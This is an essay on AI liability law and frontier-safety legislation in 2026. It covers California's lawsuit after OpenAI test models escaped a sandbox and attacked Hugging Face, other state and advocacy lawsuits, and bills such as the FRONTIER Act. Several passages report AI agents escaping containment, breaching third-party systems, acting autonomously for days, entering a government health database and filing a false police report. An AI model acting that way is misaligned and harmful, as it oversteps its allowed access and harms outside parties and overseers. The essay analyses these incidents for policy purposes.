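SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report any of this to the state, because the attack injured nobody and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face hadn't noticed it. KQED points out that nobody in government knows how many similar incidents other developers have kept to themselves.

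The attack also reopened the argument about OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several safety advocates thought the attacking models had reached that level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the threshold required a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't directly say at the time whether the models had reached the Critical level, though it paused some work on Astra in August.

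Johnston also pointed out that the attacking models had worked alone for days, so OpenAI could no longer use its February argument about autonomy. He was right about those models, but this doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability.

Other states soon became involved. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. They relied on laws that don't mention frontier AI, as California did later.

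### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to make developers monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

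This was quite a change from August 2025, when OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor urging the state to rely on federal and international safety arrangements and warning that small companies couldn't absorb the cost of complying with rules meant for large ones. A year later, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, made much the same point about OpenAI's own proposal. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said the extra costs could create a "moat" that shields established companies from new competitors, though he thought the proposed protections might be necessary anyway.

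OpenAI has an interest in the change because it had already started monitoring its models more closely, at considerable cost, and a legal requirement would make its rivals pay for similar monitoring. But the idea addresses a real gap in SB 53, and OpenAI's interest isn't a good reason to reject it. The smallest companies would be exempt unless the legislature lowered the law's revenue threshold.

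The narrow definition of an incident is a better reason for caution. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but not, for example, an agent that sent the police a false report, because that exposes nobody's confidential information. If legislators let the company that had the last accident write the definition, they may leave out different kinds of accidents that happen later.

### What California alleges

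California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a San Francisco court.

The lawsuit's first main claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's way of testing models is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

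The table compares the state's allegations with OpenAI's public statements. The allegations are taken from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and Xinhua's summary of it.

| Subject | What the state alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | It was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight | Its models did attack Hugging Face, in an "unprecedented" incident |
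| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were misusing other people's systems | It has strengthened its safeguards and monitoring since July |
| Public statements | OpenAI promised secure testing and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies | It takes misalignment seriously and has published technical and independent reports |
| Other incidents | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 cases | The state says the figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself |
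| The investigation | OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages | It has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office |

The state and OpenAI agree only that the attack happened. The state still has to prove that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, or that it misled anyone.

If the figure of 80 is right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents, and the rest came to light only because someone with legal powers asked. That is a strong argument for giving regulators access to internal records. But we can't tell from the count how serious the incidents were, or whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals, since no comparable count exists for its rivals.

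*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of the July attack. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

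The state wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, along with any profits it made from them. It also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to:

*80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000*

That is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

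### Why the state used general law

Constantin cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. That gap is an obvious reason for Bonta's choice of laws, though he doesn't explain the choice in the opening of the complaint.

The state might still have argued that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework. That would have been difficult, because OpenAI wrote that the framework's risk assessments apply to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, so they may not cover an experimental model in a test. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that by default it runs its models in isolated environments with restricted outside connections. A prosecutor could argue that what happened contradicted that statement, though OpenAI would reply that a default allows exceptions.

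The Unfair Competition Law avoids most of these problems. A court can compare what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring with what it did, without deciding whether anyone faced a catastrophe. Under this law, Bonta uses OpenAI's alleged violations of its internal policies as evidence that its assurances were misleading, so it matters less whether SB 53 made those policies binding.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The state argues that any product or service that depends on a computer or the internet could be at risk if OpenAI loses control of its agents again. A judge may accept that danger as an interference with public rights, or may want more evidence that many people have already been harmed.

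California could bring these claims because SB 53 leaves other laws in place. If the legislature had made compliance with SB 53 a defence to other state claims, OpenAI could have argued that it had not broken any AI safety rule, and the case might have ended before anyone examined its statements about monitoring.

General law can leave developers unsure what it requires, though. Before July, no developer could have looked up what "unfair" meant for a company testing hacking agents, and a judge without technical staff may now have to decide. Under OpenAI's proposed monitoring rule, companies would at least know in advance what to do.

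### Florida's suit and the advocacy groups' suit

On June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, over a different kind of harm. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

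According to PPC Land (2026), Florida's complaint has ten counts and runs to more than 80 pages. The state alleges deceptive practices, public nuisance, negligence and strict liability. It seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

By November, Boone reported, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the product. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting. Most of these harms fall outside frontier AI laws like SB 53.

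On November 12, four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed a much broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Like the state, they are suing under the Unfair Competition Law, but they ask only for court orders, not money.

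Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. It also quotes the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly." Two days before the plaintiffs sued, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

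The groups have a point that a company can't easily call a danger unforeseeable after warning investors about it. But if such warnings lead to lawsuits, companies' lawyers will advise them to issue fewer, and the public would know less. The groups' request is also far more ambitious than California's. To grant it, a judge would have to decide that five companies' development programmes are too dangerous to continue, a decision that Congress and the state legislatures have so far declined to make.

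### Has any developer used compliance as a defence?

OpenAI claimed compliance with SB 53 when it responded to the Midas Project, but it did so in a statement to a reporter, not as a legal defence. The Associated Press, AFP and Xinhua reports on the California lawsuit mention no compliance defence. The main reports on the Florida and advocacy-group lawsuits date from the day of filing, so they mostly give the plaintiffs' side.

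OpenAI's public reply to California is closer to the failed defence of the tug owners in *The T. J. Hooper*, who argued that others in their business did the same. OpenAI can add that AI developers, unlike the tug owners, have no reliable fix available. The state can answer that closer monitoring was available before July, since OpenAI introduced it soon afterwards.

Compliance would be a limited defense against a claim that OpenAI misled the public, because a company can follow every safety rule and still describe its practices dishonestly. It could help more against Florida's negligence count, because a jury can consider it. But pleading compliance would let the state's lawyers investigate it. They could ask for the internal records on Astra and find out whether anyone ever assigned it a tier for loss of control.

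## Should developers get legal protection for meeting a standard?

Developers should get some credit in court for good outside evidence that their precautions work, but no proposal so far describes a check thorough enough to justify immunity. An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would have given developers near-total legal protection after a mass disaster in return for publishing two safety documents. It stalled. The main federal bill of 2026 would require much better evidence and give developers no protection from victims' lawsuits, but it would make the private organisations that check the largest developers almost impossible to sue.

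### Immunity for publishing a plan

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate in February 2026. According to the bill's official page, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report on its website. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

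The protection therefore applied only to the most severe harm. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that seriously injured 99 people, the victims could sue the developer for negligence, but with 100 seriously injured, they would have to prove that the developer was reckless or had acted on purpose.

Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious danger and going ahead anyway. A developer might be reckless if it released a model after seeing it help with a weapon in testing, but merely negligent, and so still immune, if it never ran the test. Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual legal test for companies engaged in very dangerous activities, and that intent would be especially hard to prove with AI.

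Developers could also qualify without meeting the bill's own requirements for the two documents. The bill would have deemed a developer compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or made an agreement with a federal agency that met certain conditions. As the official synopsis describes it, the European route required a developer only to agree to the rules, not to follow them. Illinois would have given that agreement more weight than the EU does, where even following the Code of Practice is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

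OpenAI argued that SB 3444's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". A better argument for limiting liability after a catastrophe is that a claim far larger than a developer's assets can't make the developer much more careful. But the nuclear and vaccine laws that limit liability also set up funds for victims, whereas SB 3444 would have left victims with nothing from a developer that was only careless.

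Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill, SB 3261. That bill would have required developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

The Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times. On May 22 it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where bills often remain until they lapse. SB 3444 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. Illinois did pass SB 315, which requires outside audits and does not change victims' existing rights.

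### Private certifiers

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has proposed requiring more proof and giving less protection. Under the plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a government would license private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers met them. Joining would be voluntary. A developer that joined and met the standard could not be sued in tort for harm caused by customers who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

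Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, so he wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. He also wants them to certify the whole company rather than each model, so that the certificate covers models used only internally and doesn't go out of date with every update. This is an advantage over aircraft-style certification, which covers a fixed design.

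The protection covers only misuse. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to build a computer worm, the worm's victims couldn't sue the developer for ordinary negligence. They could still sue if the worm instead escaped while the developer's own researchers were testing the model.

Certification should arguably not protect developers from claims over misuse. The people harmed are usually strangers to the developer, and the criminal may be abroad or too poor to pay compensation. The certifier's judgement would replace the court's, so these victims would depend entirely on a private body they had no part in choosing. However, a developer has less control over its customers than over its own laboratory, and fear of unlimited claims over misuse could lead it to withhold a useful model from everyone.

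Certifiers competing for business might develop better tests, or they might scrutinise developers less. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and would have the government license and oversee the certifiers. His plan therefore still depends on a regulator, and officials who can't judge a developer's safety may also struggle to judge the people who certify it.

Ball later wrote a model federal bill with a different emphasis, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. One of its stated purposes is to "clarify and reinforce the common law". In *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball explained that the bill would stop states from passing certain AI laws, including disclosure mandates, for three years, but that courts could keep applying existing general law, including the common law, to AI.

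### The SAFETY Act of 2002

The United States already gives some companies protection from lawsuits in return for a government review. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, companies that made security products worried that a single failure during a terrorist attack could ruin them. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to keep them in the market. The law offers two levels of protection, both limited to claims arising from an act of terrorism.

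At the first level, the Department of Homeland Security designates a product as a qualified anti-terrorism technology. The seller must carry liability insurance, so at least some money is available for victims. The department sets the required amount, taking into account how much coverage the seller can buy without badly distorting the product's price. The seller's liability can't exceed that amount, and victims can't win punitive damages.

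At the second level, the department certifies the product after a more comprehensive review of its design, including whether it will perform as intended and is safe to use. Courts then presume that the government contractor defence protects the seller, much as if the government had approved the design of a military helicopter. A victim can overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department.

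This presumption is called rebuttable, but proof that the product was badly designed doesn't rebut it. Proof that the seller discovered a defect after certification and did nothing doesn't rebut it either, at least on a plain reading. A legislature could easily copy this wording into an AI law and describe the result as a moderate compromise.

Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Las Vegas show how far the protection might reach. In October 2017, a gunman in a hotel owned by MGM Resorts fired on a concert and killed 60 people. MGM had no certification, but the concert's security company did. MGM asked federal courts to declare that it owed the victims nothing, arguing that the Act also protected the security company's customers. The department had never declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled for $800 million before any court ruled on the argument.

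The same question would arise immediately in AI. If a certificate protected everyone who built on a certified model, a bank or hospital that used the model carelessly might claim that protection even though nobody had checked what it was doing.

The Act is a better precedent than SB 3444 because the government reviews evidence before granting protection. It has done so for software, including malware-detection products made by the security company FireEye. But a malware detector has a defined job, and the department would find it much harder to decide whether a general-purpose model performs "as intended". Extending the Act to all frontier AI would also mean protecting the source of a danger instead of a defence against it.

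### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four other members from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has its own duties and those of the tier below.

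| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire a yearly compliance auditor |
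| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, would also judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. None of the state laws requires anyone to make that judgement.

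The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the verifier to report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If the verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic danger to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

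The bill's definition of a serious incident is broader than the states'. Loss of control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

The test for "good enough" is weaker than it looks. A verifier would ask whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that a model should bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

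*4% × $1 trillion = $40 billion*

The benefits are larger, so the model passes. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion would cut the chance of disaster to 2%, preventing $20 billion in expected harm. A court applying the ordinary negligence test would say the developer should have added it. The bill's definition compares only the total benefits with the total risk, so it wouldn't require the safeguard. A model with enormous benefits could therefore meet the definition while remaining needlessly dangerous. The Commerce Department could write stricter minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, but this gap is a strong reason not to let a favourable report end a lawsuit.

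A developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day of each violation. State attorneys general could also sue for these penalties if they had opted in to receiving the reports. Very large developers could be fined for violations such as refusing the verifier access or failing to answer its report. But the list of violations does not expressly include failing to make the changes the verifier recommended, though Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

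The Secretary could respond to an imminent danger by ordering a developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days, during which courts could lift it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding. Breaking either order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison. The government could use only these powers to stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might have prevented the improvised export-control action against Anthropic in June.

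### What the FRONTIER Act would do to lawsuits

The bill doesn't mention tort claims against developers. It doesn't give a compliant developer immunity, a defence or a presumption that it took reasonable care, and it doesn't create a new right for victims to sue. Compliance would remain ordinary evidence, as it is in most American courts now.

The bill preempts state law in only three areas related to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits or verifies them, and which incidents they report to government. States couldn't adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. Those laws already exist, so "new" is an odd choice of word, and a court might have to decide what it means.

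The bill preserves "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. Negligence and product liability law apply to everyone, so a victim of a computer worm could still argue that the developer should have added a filter. California's claims against OpenAI under its general business and nuisance laws would probably survive too. The bill's effect on special liability laws for AI developers, such as the Rhode Island proposal, is less clear because they target developers and so fall outside that exception. But a duty to compensate victims is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, so the ban shouldn't apply to them.

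The least certain claims are those that overlap with the three areas. Suppose victims argue that a developer should have warned the public about a dangerous test result. The developer could reply that the victims are asking a court to impose a disclosure requirement. The victims could cite the exception for general law, which is a good answer but might not be enough after the Supreme Court's Roundup and airbag rulings. Congress could avoid years of argument by adding one sentence saying the Act doesn't limit claims for damages under state common law.

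If states could no longer enforce their frontier safety laws, victims would find it hard to use a breach of those laws as proof of negligence. But the federal bill also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so victims could try to use a breach of that duty instead.

The bill's explicit protection from lawsuits is for verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion because a verifier had lied in its report would have no claim against the verifier. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects suppliers of emergency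 medicines.

Verifiers may need some protection, because few organisations would accept a fee of a few million dollars if they could end up owing billions. But Congress could solve that problem by capping damages at several times the verifier's fees, while leaving the verifier liable for ordinary carelessness up to that amount.

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee. It was still before Energy and Commerce in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven other AI measures got further than most bills do by clearing committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

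In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged an earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act, to be the best federal framework anyone had proposed but harmful overall, because it displaced too much state law. More generally, a federal bill that sets a stronger standard can still leave developers less accountable if the state laws it displaces did more to hold them accountable.

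### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would have required outside evaluators to assess developers and would have displaced state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Critics who wanted strict regulation were dismayed, partly because they had expected more from Anthropic.

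In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim identified several ways the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any official standards to meet. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

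Commerce would also have needed a court order to stop a dangerous model. It would have had to make its own case, and the court would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would have had to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

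Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, argued that the power to stop a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. This worry was reasonable, since the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models only four months earlier. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), replied that some AI mistakes could be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and defend its decision afterwards. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to Mowshowitz's position, although 45 days without ordinary court review is a long time for a company whose main product is offline.

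Cimino wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability". Injured people could therefore still seek compensation. But according to Hashim, the draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That would probably have blocked the kind of order that four advocacy groups requested in November against five AI companies.

Some of the draft's provisions were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and its ways of handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino added that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and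 in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also suggested that the danger thresholds, which the draft had copied from California, should probably be reviewed.

### Bills that add liability

Other lawmakers want to make developers easier to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, two weeks after parents told a Senate hearing that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides. The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous system. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could all bring claims, and states could pass stronger protections.

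This would settle whether software such as a chatbot is a product, a question that now takes up a good deal of time in AI lawsuits. It would help most when someone is injured while using the product. A person harmed by another user's cyberattack might still struggle to show that the developer, rather than the criminal, was responsible. The bill, which the Senate sent to its Judiciary Committee, will lapse on January 3 if Congress hasn't passed it.

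A much broader Senate proposal combines mandatory federal evaluations with new rights to sue. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* reports that advanced developers could face fines of at least $1 million a day if they don't take part in the evaluations. The proposal would preserve "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The FRONTIER Act's exception for general law probably has the same effect, but judges would have less room to doubt this if the exception also named the common law.

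These proposals are compatible with a safety standard. Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act's requirements for outside verification together with the AI LEAD Act's right to sue, and a verifier's report would then become evidence in the lawsuits. A favourable report would help a careful developer, while an unfavourable one that the developer had ignored would help the people it had harmed. That risk would push developers to follow verifiers' recommendations more strongly than the FRONTIER Act's own fines seem to.

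### Can a developer's paid checker be trusted?

Almost every plan for outside checks lets developers hire their own checkers. A randomised trial in India compared companies that hired their own checkers with companies that did not.

The state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid for the work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories over two years. The researchers left 240 factories under the usual system and randomly placed the other 233 under a new one, with four changes:

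- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of about 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

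The audits also reduced pollution, but only when the auditors had reason to tell the truth. Factories with the reformed audits cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pollution varies between factories, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell exactly how much each one contributed. Frontier developers also differ from factories in Gujarat because they are famous and journalists watch them closely. An AI verifier would have more reputation to lose than a small auditing firm, but it would also depend more on each client. If there are only five very large developers and a verifier works for two of them, losing one could cost it half its income.

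AI verifiers also have to answer vaguer questions. Two people can put the same instrument in a chimney and compare readings, but whether a model might deceive its developer is partly a matter of judgement. A lenient verifier could therefore reach a convenient answer without reporting any false numbers. Boeing's certification staff were in a similar position, and they were also paid by the company whose work they checked.

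The FRONTIER Act includes some of the Gujarat reforms. Verifiers would need a licence and would have to prove they were independent of the industry. Commerce could order a second assessment to reproduce or validate the first. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequate, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning about the problem. But the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. Because lawsuits against verifiers would be almost entirely barred, much would depend on how willing Commerce was to use its powers.

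Brundage and colleagues' 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing sets out four levels of assurance, from a limited check of a particular system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels could help legislators decide how much legal weight to give an audit. An audit based mainly on the developer's documents could count as ordinary evidence in court, and only an audit designed to detect deception should carry more weight than that. Brundage and colleagues don't think the highest level is feasible yet.

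### The wording that keeps a standard a minimum

| Proposal | Effect on developers' liability | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for mass harm unless intentional or reckless | Returned to the Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
| Ball's certification plan | No tort liability for users' misuse | Research proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | No new protection or right to sue | Introduced in the House in July 2026, not enacted |
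| Anthropic's draft | Claims for damages preserved | Draft, with a revision promised in October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | New federal right to sue | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, not enacted |

If a legislature decides to reward compliance, a presumption is safer than immunity, as long as ordinary evidence can rebut it. The law could presume that a developer with a favourable verifier's report took reasonable care, and let the victim rebut it by identifying a precaution that was available and worth its cost. That would give the developer a real advantage without requiring the verifier to have anticipated every precaution. If victims could rebut the presumption only by proving fraud, as under the SAFETY Act, they could rarely use evidence of the developer's carelessness.

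A developer that hides a danger from its verifier should lose the presumption, even if it complied in every other way. The law should let the court hearing the victim's case decide whether the developer did this, so that the exception doesn't become as hard to use as the one in Michigan's drug immunity law.

Even if a developer was honest during its assessment, its legal protection should stop if it later learns of a serious new danger and fails to act within a short, fixed time. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day deadline for verifiers to correct an out-of-date finding is a good starting point. Suppose a developer receives a favourable report in March. In June its staff discover a simple way around the filter that blocks questions about weapons, but the company does nothing, and in July someone uses that method in an attack. A certificate based only on the March evidence would still protect the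 developer, even though it had known about the flaw since June.

Protection should also expire automatically. The Department of Homeland Security normally grants SAFETY Act designations for five to eight years. That might suit a product that changes slowly, such as a metal detector, but frontier developers replace their best models within months. A favourable AI report could lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer released the model's weights or gave the model substantially more freedom to act without supervision. The developer would then have to produce new evidence, and victims would not have to prove that the old evidence was out of date.

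Finally, the developer shouldn't choose its verifier or pay it directly. Congress could require each very large developer to pay into a common fund and have Commerce assign the verifiers, rotate them every few years and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Fully random assignment might not work with so few qualified organisations, since some will have conflicts of interest or lack the right expertise. The FRONTIER Act already has Commerce collect fees from large developers to run its register, so paying verifiers the same way would be a small change to the bill.
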